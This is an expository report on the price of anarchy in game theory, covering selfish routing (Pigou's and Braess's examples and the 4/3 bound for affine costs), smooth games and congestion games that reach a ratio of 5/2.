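# The price of anarchy: when self-interested play comes close to the social optimum, and when central control is worth its cost

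## What is the price of anarchy?

The price of anarchy is a ratio from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It is the total cost to a group when each member acts in their own interest, divided by the lowest total cost possible. A ratio of 1 means that self-interest adds nothing to the group's total cost, while a ratio of 2 means that the total can be twice the minimum. Two computer scientists introduced the measure in 1999 with Internet traffic in mind, and researchers have since applied it to road networks, auctions, the placement of facilities and electricity markets.

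Self-interested people generally reach an outcome that someone with dictatorial control over everyone's actions could improve, but such control can be costly or infeasible (Roughgarden 2015, *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*). In a network as large as the Internet, for example, nobody can tell every sender of traffic which route to use. *The Price of Anarchy* (Robinson 2004) adds that the best outcome is often out of reach because there may not be enough information to compute it, or because central control may be undesirable for other reasons. Roughgarden therefore looks for conditions under which self-interested people are certain to come close to the optimum. A planner can add little when those conditions hold, so the loss from anarchy has to be weighed against the cost of control only when they fail.

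### Definitions

A game has some number k of players. Each player i picks a strategy from a set of available ones, such as a route through a network. An outcome s is a list with one strategy for every player, and the cost to player i, written Cᵢ(s), depends on the whole list and not only on that player's own entry. The social cost is normally the sum

C(s) = C₁(s) + C₂(s) + … + Cₖ(s).

The optimum, s*, is the outcome with the lowest social cost, whether or not the players would choose it.

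To say what self-interested players do, most work in the field uses the pure Nash equilibrium. This is an outcome in which no player can lower their own cost by changing only their own strategy:

Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ.

Here s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i, which stay fixed. The condition covers only changes of strategy by one player at a time, so two players who would both gain by changing together can still be in equilibrium. Much of the inefficiency comes from this. "Pure" means that each player picks one strategy instead of choosing at random among several.

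A game can have many equilibria, some much worse than others, so there are two ratios:

price of anarchy = C(worst equilibrium) / C(s*)

price of stability = C(best equilibrium) / C(s*)

Neither ratio can be below 1, since no outcome costs less than the optimum, and the two are equal when all equilibria cost the same. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure Nash equilibrium, so both ratios are undefined unless we use a weaker notion of equilibrium. For a class of games, such as all networks with a certain type of road, the price of anarchy is the largest value for any game in the class, or the limit those values approach if there is no largest.

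### How bad it can get

The definitions don't limit how large the ratio can be. One example is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard case of two people who do badly by each doing what is best for themselves. The numbers in the version below are costs, so lower is better. Player 1's cost comes first, and M is any number above 1.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | M + 1, 0 |
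| **Player 1 defects** | 0, M + 1 | M, M |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1's cost is 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1's cost is M + 1 from cooperating and M from defecting. Defecting gives player 1 the lower cost either way, and the same holds for player 2, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Its total cost is 2M, against 2 for mutual cooperation, so the price of anarchy is M, which can be arbitrarily large. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007) conclude in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* that, since no bound holds for games in general, the task is to find classes of games that do have one. The ratio is small in some everyday situations. In Pigou's 1920 example of a choice between two roads, it is only 4/3.

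The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, so its price of stability is also M. Roughgarden and Tardos use a game of shared costs to show how the two measures can differ. Suppose k players need a connection between the same two points. One link costs k in total, the other costs slightly more than 1, and the players on a link split its cost equally. If everybody is on the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who moved alone to the cheap link would pay its full cost, slightly more than 1, so nobody moves. If everybody is on the cheap link, each pays about 1/k, and again nobody moves. With 100 players, the price of anarchy is therefore almost 100, while the price of stability is exactly 1.

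The price of stability suits cases where somebody can propose an outcome but cannot enforce it. For example, the designer of a network protocol can suggest a configuration, but users are free to abandon it. The best equilibrium is the best configuration the designer can suggest that no user would gain by abandoning alone.

Even if a proposal leads players to the best equilibrium, that equilibrium may cost more than the optimum, as a variant of the same game shows. Each of k players has a private link, which costs 1/i for player i, and all of them can instead share one link that costs slightly more than 1. Sharing is optimal, but player k's share would be slightly more than 1/k, so player k takes the private link. That raises the others' shares, so player k − 1 leaves too, and so on until everyone has left. The only equilibrium therefore costs 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, about 5.2 for 100 players.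 Roughgarden and Tardos report that no game of this kind with k players has a price of stability above this sum.

Many games involve benefits rather than costs. Welfare, the total value created, then measures how good an outcome is, and the optimum is the outcome with the highest welfare. Authors differ on which welfare goes in the numerator of the ratio. Roughgarden divides the welfare of the worst equilibrium by that of the optimum, which gives a fraction of at most 1. *Inefficiency of Equilibria* (2026), a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, puts the optimum in the numerator, so the ratio is at least 1, as it is for costs.

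The Edinburgh slides use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. Total welfare is highest, at 12, when both swerve, but then either driver would do better by going straight. In the pure equilibria, exactly one driver swerves and welfare is 9. The price of anarchy is 12/9, or 4/3, if the optimum is divided by the equilibrium welfare, and 3/4 if the division is reversed. This report uses the second convention for welfare, so a guarantee of 3/4 means that every equilibrium reaches at least three quarters of the best possible total. For costs, it divides the equilibrium cost by the optimal cost, which gives a ratio of at least 1.

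### How to read the ratio

An upper bound on the price of anarchy applies to every equilibrium of the game. That is its main attraction, because predicting which of several equilibria a group of people will reach is difficult, and with such a bound nobody has to try. It also puts a ceiling on what a planner could achieve. If the price of anarchy is at most ρ, then for any equilibrium s

C(s) − C(s*) ≤ (1 − 1/ρ) · C(s).

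With ρ = 4/3, even a perfect planner can remove at most a quarter of the present cost. If running the central system costs K, in the same units, control can lower the total cost only if K is less than C(s) − C(s*). A small ρ is often enough to rule this out without studying the particular case further.

A large price of anarchy does not establish that control is worth having, because the players may already be at a good equilibrium, as they would be in the cost-sharing game if everyone had started on the cheap link. A small price of anarchy can also hide a large total loss. If a country's drivers spend ten billion hours a year on the road, a price of anarchy of 1.01 still allows a loss of nearly 100 million hours.

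Robinson counts it as an advantage that a ratio stays constant as a problem scales and does not depend on the kind of quantity measured. The ratio does stay the same when the unit changes, for instance from minutes to hours, but not when a fixed amount is added to everybody's cost. In the prisoner's dilemma above with M = 5, the ratio is 5. If we add 10 to every entry in the table, the players face the same choices and lose the same total of 8 by defecting, but the ratio drops to 30/22, or about 1.36. So the ratio is meaningful only when the costs have a natural zero, as money and travel time do. Roughgarden and Tardos similarly reserve the quantitative approach for games whose payoffs have a concrete interpretation, and they mention a few economists who measured the loss as a difference instead.

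The price of anarchy also doesn't describe the typical case. A class of games may have a price of anarchy of 2 because of one contrived example, while nearly every game that people play comes within a few per cent of the optimum. An analysis of the average equilibrium would be useful, but Roughgarden and Tardos call such analyses "notoriously difficult to define in a meaningful and analytically tractable way". Such an analysis requires assumptions about how likely each game and each equilibrium is, and there is seldom a good basis for them.

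How much fairness counts depends on the choice of objective. If the objective is to minimize the sum of costs, an outcome in which one player bears a cost of 9 and another bears 0 is better than one in which both bear 5. Those who object to this can judge an outcome by the cost to its worst-off player instead, and the price of anarchy may then change a great deal.

Roughgarden and Tardos use a scheduling game to show how much the price of anarchy depends on the measure of social cost. Each of m people sends one identical job to one of m identical machines, and each person's cost is the number of jobs on their machine. In one equilibrium, everybody chooses a machine at random. This is a mixed equilibrium, meaning that the players randomise and none can lower their expected cost by doing anything else. The expected sum of the costs is then 2 − 1/m times the optimum, which is always less than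 double. In the same equilibrium, however, the expected load on the most crowded machine grows without limit as m increases, roughly in proportion to log m / log log m, although the optimum puts one job on each machine.

The formula also leaves out the costs of reaching the optimum, including collecting the information a planner needs, enforcing the plan, changing people's habits and absorbing the planner's mistakes. It omits any benefits of competition that build up over time. At a 2004 workshop on power and communication networks that Robinson reported on, the electrical engineer Ross Baldick objected that models of power systems are nearly always static. High prices attract new generators, which push prices down again, and Baldick thought this might be the main benefit of deregulating electricity. The price of anarchy misses this benefit because it compares one equilibrium with one optimum.

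### Where the idea came from

Economists and game theorists knew long before 1999 that equilibria can be inefficient. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) measured that inefficiency by comparing the social optimum with the worst equilibrium. Earlier work had used the best equilibrium, which they argued assumes some implicit coordination. They wanted to know how much a system loses when there is no coordination.

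Their model was essentially the scheduling game above, with parallel network links in place of machines, jobs of any size, and the load on the busiest link as the social cost. The simplest case has two identical links and two agents with one unit of traffic each. If each agent picks a link by tossing a coin, they share a link half the time, for a load of 2, and use different links half the time, for a load of 1. The expected load on the busiest link is 3/2, and the optimum is 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that 3/2 is the worst possible ratio for two identical links, for any number of agents sending any amounts of traffic.

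Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou originally called the measure the "coordination ratio". The name "price of anarchy" first appeared in a 2001 paper by Papadimitriou alone. The two adopted it in the journal version of their paper, *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), because the old term had faded from use. Schulz and Stier Moses studied the price of stability in 2003, and Anshelevich and colleagues named it in 2004.

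The measure takes its form from theoretical computer science, where researchers already used worst-case ratios to express how much an algorithm loses when it has too little computing time or must act before it has all the data. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the same kind of ratio to express the loss from a lack of coordination. Economists had not worked this way. Papadimitriou explained in Robinson's article that for economists the social optimum is usually not an option, whereas computer scientists are used to engineered systems in which it is "the status quo".

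The result that made the idea popular grew out of a lunchtime talk at Berkeley in the autumn of 1999. The speaker, Leonard Schulman, described a traffic paradox in which a new road makes every journey slower. Papadimitriou, in the audience, noted that the ratio in that example was 4/3 and asked whether one could bound the loss for all such networks. Éva Tardos, who was visiting from Cornell, took up the question with her student Roughgarden, and within a few months they had answered it for networks in which delay rises linearly with traffic. Their paper and the earlier one that introduced the idea shared the 2012 Gödel Prize, an annual award in theoretical computer science, with a paper by Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen on designing rules for self-interested participants. According to the award citation, the EATCS's *The Gödel Prize 2012* (2012), the three papers laid the foundation for the rapid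 growth of algorithmic game theory.

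## How much does selfish routing lose?

Papadimitriou's question after the lunchtime talk at Berkeley was about a traffic model that transport researchers had used since the 1950s. In this model, each driver, or sender of data, takes the quickest route available, and a route's travel time depends on how many others take it. The answer for this model is unusually complete. The worst possible loss depends on how steeply travel times rise with traffic and on almost nothing else about the network.

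### Traffic as a flow

A network is a set of junctions joined by one-way roads. Each road e has a cost function cₑ, where cₑ(x) is the time a driver takes to travel the road when it carries an amount x of traffic. Travel time never falls as traffic increases, and it has no sudden jumps. Fixed amounts of traffic must get from certain junctions to others, for instance one unit from a suburb s to a train station t.

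The model is nonatomic, which means that each driver makes up a negligible share of the traffic. Traffic can therefore divide among the routes in any proportion, like a fluid. An outcome is a flow, which specifies how much traffic takes each route. If xₑ is the resulting traffic on road e, the social cost is the total time that all drivers spend on the roads:

C(x) = the sum over all roads e of xₑ · cₑ(xₑ).

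In 1952 John Wardrop, a British transport researcher, described the traffic flow to expect when every driver wants the quickest journey. All the routes in use between two points take the same time, and no unused route would be quicker. This flow, now called a Wardrop equilibrium, is the counterpart of a pure Nash equilibrium for a continuum of players. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, trace the idea to an 1841 work by Kohl. Wardrop's second principle describes the flow a planner would want, the one with the lowest average journey time. Because the amount of traffic is fixed, this flow also has the lowest total journey time, so it is the social optimum.

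### Pigou's two roads

*Selfish Routing* (Roughgarden, 2002) retells Pigou's example as a commute. Two roads lead from the suburb to the station. One is a long, wide highway that takes one hour however many people use it. The other is short and narrow, and takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it.

The narrow road never takes more than an hour, and it takes less as long as anybody is on the highway. Everyone therefore ends up on the narrow road, which then takes a full hour, and the equilibrium cost is 1. If a planner sends only a fraction x of the drivers down the narrow road, the total is

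x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1,

which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The average journey drops from 60 minutes to 45, and the price of anarchy is 1 / (3/4) = 4/3.

Nobody loses from the planner's scheme, since the half on the highway still take an hour and the other half now take 30 minutes. It is not an equilibrium, though, because anybody on the highway could save half an hour by switching. Drivers who switch count their own travel time and ignore the delay they cause to others. On a road with cost function c, one more driver adds c(x) to the total as their own time and a further x · c′(x) by slowing down the x drivers already there. On the narrow road this sum is 2x, which equals the highway's 1 at x = 1/2. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, use the general result that if x · c(x) is convex on every road, the optimum is the flow that would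 be an equilibrium if each road took c(x) + x · c′(x) instead of c(x). Tolls, discussed later, aim to charge drivers for the missing term, x · c′(x).

### Braess's paradox

In Pigou's example, selfish routing denies some drivers a faster trip. In an example that the mathematician Dietrich Braess published in 1968, adding a road makes every driver worse off when drivers choose their routes selfishly.

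At first there are two routes from s to t, one through junction v and one through junction w. The roads from s to v and from w to t are narrow and take x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use them. The roads from v to t and from s to w always take one hour. The routes are equally good, so half the drivers take each, and every trip lasts 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 hours.

Now suppose a new road from v to w takes no time to drive. It opens a zigzag route, s to v to w to t, that uses both narrow roads and neither slow one. If a fraction z of the drivers take the zigzag and the rest split evenly between the old routes, each narrow road carries (1 + z)/2 of the drivers. The zigzag then takes 1 + z hours and each old route takes 3/2 + z/2. The zigzag is quicker for every z below 1, so drivers keep switching to it until everyone uses it. All three routes then take 2 hours, so nobody gains by switching back,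 and everyone's commute is longer than the 90 minutes it took before the new road opened.

The average journey takes 3/2 + z²/2 hours. The planner therefore does best by leaving the new road empty (z = 0), and the price of anarchy is again 2 / (3/2) = 4/3.

### Why affine travel times lose at most a third

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that no network with affine travel times does worse than these two examples, however many roads, starting points and destinations it has. Affine means that cₑ(x) = aₑx + bₑ, with aₑ and bₑ not negative. The original proof took several pages, and Correa and colleagues later found one that takes a few lines.

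Let x be an equilibrium flow and let y be any other flow that carries the same traffic, such as the optimum. Start by freezing the travel time on every road at its equilibrium value, cₑ(xₑ). At those times every driver is already on a quickest route, so moving the drivers around cannot reduce the total:

C(x) = Σ cₑ(xₑ) · xₑ ≤ Σ cₑ(xₑ) · yₑ.

This is the equilibrium inequality. Its right-hand side is the hypothetical time the drivers would spend if they switched to y while the travel time on each road stayed the same.

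Next, compare the fictitious cost with the true cost of y, one road at a time. For an affine road the fictitious cost is aₑxₑyₑ + bₑyₑ. Any two numbers satisfy

x · y ≤ y² + x²/4,

because y² − xy + x²/4 is the square (y − x/2)² and cannot be negative. Hence

cₑ(xₑ) · yₑ ≤ (aₑyₑ² + bₑyₑ) + aₑxₑ²/4.

The bracket is the true cost of road e under y. The last term is at most a quarter of xₑ · cₑ(xₑ), the cost of the same road at equilibrium. Adding up over all the roads gives

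C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/4,

and so C(x) ≤ (4/3) · C(y). With y as the optimum, this is the theorem.

The proof also shows when selfish routing loses a full third. Every road that slows down with traffic must carry twice as much at equilibrium as at the optimum, and every road in use at equilibrium must take no time when empty. Pigou's and Braess's networks satisfy both conditions, but real roads do not satisfy the second. *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, by Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, shows that if each road takes at least a fraction η of its equilibrium time when empty, the quarter in the proof shrinks to (1 − η)/4. If congestion at most doubles every travel time, η is 1/2 and the bound drops from 4/3 to 8/7, or about 1.14.

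At the other extreme, selfish routing loses nothing if every road has the form cₑ(x) = aₑx, with no fixed part. One more driver on such a road adds 2aₑx to total travel time, twice the driver's own travel time, so the quickest route for the driver is also the one that adds least to the total. Selfish routing can lose only when travel time rises proportionally faster with traffic on some roads than on others.

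The theorem also limits how much closing roads can help in Braess's paradox. When all traffic has the same start and destination, an equilibrium with some roads closed is also a possible flow on the full network, so its total travel time is at least 3/4 of that in the full network's equilibrium. Roughgarden and Tardos apply this to a mechanical version of the paradox, in which a weight hangs from strings and springs and rises when a taut string is cut. Distance corresponds to travel time and force to traffic. Cutting strings or springs therefore cannot raise the weight to less than 3/4 of its original distance below the support.

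### Why the shape of the network does not matter

A large network with many origins and destinations does not raise the worst-case price of anarchy, even though drivers on different journeys can get in each other's way. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that for any class of cost functions that includes the constants, two parallel roads are enough to produce the worst ratio or come arbitrarily close to it. The proof needed a mild convexity condition, which Correa and colleagues later removed.

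The proof generalises the one for affine roads. Take a cost function c and an amount of traffic r, and build a copy of Pigou's example in which one road has cost c and the other has constant cost c(r). At equilibrium all the traffic takes the first road, and the total cost is r · c(r). If a planner puts y on that road and the rest on the other, the total cost is y · c(y) + (r − y) · c(r). Let α be the largest ratio of the equilibrium cost to the planner's cost, over all functions c in the class and all r and y.

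Now go back to an arbitrary network, with equilibrium x and alternative y. The definition of α applies to each road separately, with xₑ in the role of r:

yₑ · cₑ(yₑ) + (xₑ − yₑ) · cₑ(xₑ) ≥ xₑ · cₑ(xₑ) / α.

Summed over all roads, the first terms give C(y), the middle terms total zero or less by the equilibrium inequality, and the right-hand side gives C(x)/α. So C(y) ≥ C(x)/α, and no network in the class has a ratio above α. The proof depends on the network only through the equilibrium inequality, which holds on every network. This version of the proof is in Roughgarden (2007), *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*.

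Roughgarden takes this to mean that, even in the most complicated network, the worst losses come from users who "cannot resist overcongesting" a route that is useful in moderation. The result also replaces a search through all possible networks with a calculation on one function at a time.

Roughgarden's result depends on every driver taking the quickest route. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, study drivers who accept any route at most a fraction ε slower than the quickest. Suppose a trip consists of ten of Pigou's two-road choices in a row. At equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road every time, and the trip takes 10 hours. If each driver instead takes the highway at exactly one of the ten places, with the drivers spread evenly, every narrow road carries 9/10 of the traffic and a trip takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours.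 The quickest route, which uses the narrow road every time, would then take 9 hours. The drivers therefore accept a route about 1 per cent slower than the quickest, and each driver's trip is 9 per cent shorter than at equilibrium.

Here the shape of the network does matter. In networks that consist only of roads joined end to end or side by side, with at most h roads on any route, a small tolerance ε can cut the total by at most a fraction of about hε. In networks with a Braess-style zigzag, the saving can be of order √ε, which is much larger for small ε, even if no route has more than three roads. The same tolerance can also increase the total, and in networks with a zigzag the possible increase is also of order √ε.

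### How the loss grows with steepness

Since two roads suffice, finding the worst case for steeper cost functions is a short exercise. Replace the narrow road's travel time x by xᵖ. At equilibrium everybody still takes it, at a cost of 1. The full cost of one more driver is now (p + 1)xᵖ, and setting this equal to the highway's 1 gives x = (p + 1)^(−1/p) as the best share for the narrow road. The optimal cost is then 1 − p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p), so the price of anarchy is

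1 / (1 − p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)).

Roughgarden showed that this is the exact worst case for all networks whose cost functions are polynomials of degree at most p without negative coefficients. The figures below are for a highway time of 60 minutes.

| Degree p | Share on the narrow road at the optimum | Their journey | Average journey at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 min | 45 min | 1.333 |
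| 2 | 58% | 20 min | 37 min | 1.626 |
| 3 | 63% | 15 min | 32 min | 1.896 |
| 4 | 67% | 12 min | 28 min | 2.151 |
| 10 | 79% | 5 min | 17 min | 3.51 |

The ratio has no upper limit and grows in proportion to p/ln p. At p = 100 it is about 18. The planner then keeps fewer than 5 per cent of drivers on the highway, which cuts everyone else's journey from an hour to about 36 seconds. A very steep cost function describes a road that runs freely until it is nearly full and then jams, so holding back a few drivers keeps it moving. Roughgarden and Tardos proved a bound that holds however steep the cost function is, but it compares the equilibrium with an optimum for twice as much traffic, and it belongs with the discussion of partial control.

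Degree 4 matters most in practice, because traffic engineers commonly use a formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads (BPR) recommended in 1964. In a BPR function, travel time is a constant plus a fourth power:

c(x) = T · (1 + B · (x/k)⁴),

where T is the time on the empty road, k is the road's capacity and B is a constant. The price of anarchy for networks of such roads is therefore at most 2.151. To get near that figure, congestion has to multiply travel times many times over. If it at most doubles the time on every road, Correa and colleagues bring the bound down to 1.365. For comparison, they cite 2005 figures from the Texas Transportation Institute in which Los Angeles, the most congested city in the United States, had travel times 1.75 times those on empty roads. That figure is an average over the city, however, and the bound requires the condition to hold on each road, so it does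 not strictly follow that Los Angeles loses less than 36.5 per cent. Measured losses come later in the report.

In data networks, the average delay on a link that can handle u packets per second is often taken as 1/(u − x), which rises sharply as traffic x approaches u. Roughgarden found that the worst-case price of anarchy is then ½(1 + √(u/(u − R))), where u is now the smallest capacity of any link and R is the total traffic. If R is 75 per cent of u, the price of anarchy is at most 1.5. At 99 per cent it can reach 5.5, and it grows without limit as R approaches u.

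Even with the worst cost functions, the loss is large only for certain amounts of traffic. Suppose the total traffic on Pigou's original roads is r instead of 1. Up to r = 1/2, both the drivers and the planner use only the narrow road, so nothing is lost. Above 1/2 the planner sends some drivers onto the highway, but drivers choose it themselves only when r exceeds 1. The ratio of selfish to optimal travel time rises to 4/3 at r = 1, then falls to 8/7 at r = 2. It approaches 1 in very heavy traffic, because most drivers then take the highway with or without a planner, which takes them the same time either way.

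Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, prove that this pattern is general for affine roads. Drivers change the set of routes they use at exactly twice the levels of demand at which the planner does. Between such changes, the ratio is always highest at one end of the range, as it is here at r = 1. A measurement at a single level of traffic can therefore miss the peak.

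### Why all equilibria cost the same

In nonatomic routing the price of anarchy and the price of stability coincide. Several equilibrium flows may exist, but they all have the same social cost. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved this in 1956 with a quantity now known as a potential. For each road, take the area under its cost curve from zero traffic up to xₑ, and add up these areas:

Φ(x) = Σ ∫₀^{xₑ} cₑ(t) dt.

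Moving a little traffic from one route to another changes Φ by the amount moved times the difference between the two routes' current travel times. So Φ is lowest exactly at the equilibria, the flows in which nobody can find a quicker route.

Because travel times never fall as traffic rises, Φ is convex, shaped like a bowl that may have a flat bottom. If two equilibrium flows both lie at the bottom, Φ is constant on the line between them. Each road's area must then change at a constant rate along that line. That rate is proportional to the road's travel time, so the travel time cannot change between the two flows. Each road and each journey therefore takes the same time in both equilibria, and the total travel time is the same.

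This agreement can fail when the model changes slightly. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, gives a version of Pigou's example with a finite number of drivers. With two drivers, the narrow road takes as many hours as it has drivers, and the highway always takes 2. Both drivers taking the narrow road is an equilibrium, and so is one driver taking each road, because in either case neither driver gains by switching. The total travel time is 4 hours in the first equilibrium and 3 in the second. The worst-case price of anarchy for affine roads also rises, from 4/3 to 5/2, when each driver is large enough to affect travel times.

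Selfish routing can lose more when there are limits on how much traffic a road can carry. Correa and colleagues take Braess's network with the zigzag, allow at most half of the traffic on each narrow road, and add a detour that takes M hours. If half the drivers take the zigzag, they fill both narrow roads and leave the other half only the detour. Nobody can move to a quicker route that still has room, so this is an equilibrium, with an average travel time of (M + 1)/2 hours. The planner's flow, with half the traffic on each of the old routes, averages 3/2 hours and is also an equilibrium. The price of anarchy therefore grows without bound as M increases, although every road is affine. The best equilibrium still obeys the same bounds as in a network without such limits, so with affine roads its average travel time is at most 4/3 of the optimum.

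## Which games guarantee a near-optimal outcome?

The proof that equilibrium traffic with affine travel times is at most a third worse than the optimum uses the equilibrium only in its first step. The second step is algebra that holds for any two flows. Roughgarden noticed that many proofs about games unrelated to traffic follow the same plan, and turned the second step into a condition that one can check for any game. If a game meets the condition, all its equilibria are within a known factor of the optimum.

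### Smooth games

Take two outcomes of a game, s and s*. The players are currently at s. Each of them in turn considers moving alone to the strategy they have in s*, while everybody else stays put. Player i's cost after that move is Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ). The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes s and s*,

Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

The left-hand side adds up the cost that each of the k players would face by switching alone to their strategy in s*, so it is not the cost of any single outcome. In s*, everybody has moved and the strategies fit together, but a player who moves alone finds the others still at their old strategies, perhaps crowding the road that player needs. Smoothness limits how much the players' current choices can harm each other's alternatives by requiring this sum to be at most a fixed multiple of C(s*) plus a fixed multiple of C(s).

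The prisoner's dilemma can violate this inequality. Let s be mutual defection, with total cost 2M, and let s* be mutual cooperation, with total cost 2. A player who cooperates against a defector bears a cost of M + 1, so the left-hand side is 2(M + 1) and the right-hand side is 2λ + 2μM. For any fixed λ and any fixed μ below 1, the left-hand side is larger when M is large enough.

If a game is (λ, μ)-smooth with μ below 1, every pure Nash equilibrium s costs at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum s*. The proof takes three lines:

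1. C(s) = Σ Cᵢ(s), by the definition of social cost
2. Σ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ), **because s is an equilibrium**
3. Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s), because the game is smooth

Together they give C(s) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s). Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives the bound.

Only line 2 uses the assumption that the outcome is an equilibrium, and it needs only that no player gains by switching to their strategy in the optimum. Line 3 is true of every outcome, so the same bound also covers many players who never reach an equilibrium, as the next section explains.

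A game is usually smooth for many pairs (λ, μ). Roughgarden calls the smallest value of λ/(1 − μ) over these pairs the robust price of anarchy. It is the best bound a smoothness proof can give, and the true price of anarchy may be lower. The routing proof ended with C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/4, so λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, which gives a bound of 4/3.

### When each player counts

In a congestion game, each of k players chooses a bundle of resources, such as servers or the roads that make up a route, from a list of permitted bundles. When resource e has x users, each of them incurs a cost cₑ(x), and a player's total cost is the sum over the chosen bundle. The routing model of the previous section had a continuum of drivers, but here each player adds a full unit to the load. Costs are again affine, cₑ(x) = aₑx + bₑ.

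To check smoothness, let xₑ be the number of users of resource e in s, and x*ₑ the number in s*. If a player moves alone to their bundle in s*, each resource in it has at most xₑ + 1 users, because the newcomer joins those already there. Exactly x*ₑ players have e in their s* bundle, so

Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ Σₑ (aₑ(xₑ + 1) + bₑ) · x*ₑ.

The + 1 is the whole difference from the earlier model, where one more driver made no difference to the travel time. To deal with it, we need an inequality that holds for all whole numbers y and z from 0 upwards:

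y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Multiplying by 3 and collecting terms turns this into 5y² − 3y − 3yz + z² ≥ 0. If y = 0, the left-hand side is z². If y = 1, it is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is negative only between z = 1 and z = 2, so never for a whole number. If y is 2 or more, the left-hand side is smallest at z = 3y/2, where it equals 11y²/4 − 3y, which is positive.

Now put x*ₑ for y and xₑ for z, multiply by aₑ, and add the fixed part, for which bₑy ≤ (5/3)bₑy + (1/3)bₑz is obvious. Summing over the resources gives

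Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ (5/3) · C(s*) + (1/3) · C(s).

So every congestion game with affine costs is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, and its price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. The bound holds for any number of players and any arrangement of the resources. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used this inequality to prove it in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games* (2005), and Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein proved it independently the same year in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*.

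### A game that reaches 5/2

Apart from y = z = 0, the two sides of the inequality are equal only when y = 1 and z is 1 or 2. A game can therefore reach 5/2 only if each resource whose cost rises with use has one user at the optimum and one or two at the equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found a game that reaches 5/2, with three players and six resources, in which each resource's cost to each user equals its number of users.

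| Player | Small bundle | Large bundle |
|---|---|---|
| A | u1, v1 | u2, v2, v3 |
| B | u2, v2 | u3, v3, v1 |
| C | u3, v3 | u1, v1, v2 |

If everybody takes the small bundle, each resource has one user, each player pays 1 + 1 = 2, and the total is 6.

If everybody takes the large bundle, each u has one user and each v has two. Player A is alone on u2, shares v2 with C and shares v3 with B, so A's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The other two players have the same cost, so the total is 15.

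If A alone switches to the small bundle, it shares u1 with C and v1 with both B and C. Its cost is then 2 + 3 = 5, the same as before, so A gains nothing by switching. The same is true of B and C, so the large bundles are an equilibrium. Their total cost is 15, which is 15/6 = 5/2 times that of the other outcome. Since the theorem rules out any higher ratio, 6 must be the optimum.

The small bundles are an equilibrium too, because a player who switched alone to a large bundle would raise their own cost from 2 to 6. The price of stability of this game is therefore 1, and suggesting the small bundles to the players, without enforcing the choice, could recover the whole loss of 9 units.

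The price of anarchy can also reach 5/2 in an ordinary road network. Awerbuch and colleagues use one with three junctions, U, V and W. One player travels from U to V, one from U to W, one from V to W and one from W to V. The roads back to U have no delay, and the delay on every other road equals its number of users. If all four players take the direct road, each has a delay of 1. In the bad equilibrium, all four go through the third junction, with delays of 3, 3, 2 and 2, a total of 10 instead of 4. If larger players can add more to the load than smaller ones, the worst case rises to (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618.

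The worst ratio is a little lower in very small games, at 2 for two players. For games where all N players choose from the same list of bundles, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias give a worst ratio of (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), which is about 1.86 for three players and 2.29 for ten.

These guarantees apply to the total cost and do not protect individual players. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias describe a chain of k short roads that one player must travel from end to end. Each short road also has k − 1 local players, who can take either that road or a private detour of k roads. The cost of using a road equals the number of players on it. With k = 10 there are 91 players. If all the locals take the detours, every player has a cost of 10 and the total is 910. If all the locals take the short roads, each still has a cost of 10, so none gains by switching to a detour, and the total is 1,000. The player who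 travels the whole chain bears all of the extra 90, with a cost of 100 instead of 10. For the cost to the worst-off player, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the square root of the number of players.

### Firms that compete for locations

For games about benefits, the inequality turns round. Write Πᵢ(s) for player i's payoff and W(s) for welfare. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes,

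Σ Πᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · W(s*) − μ · W(s).

The same three lines show that every pure equilibrium reaches at least a fraction λ/(1 + μ) of the best possible welfare. The players' payoffs need only sum to at most W, so some of the value may go to people who are not players, such as customers.

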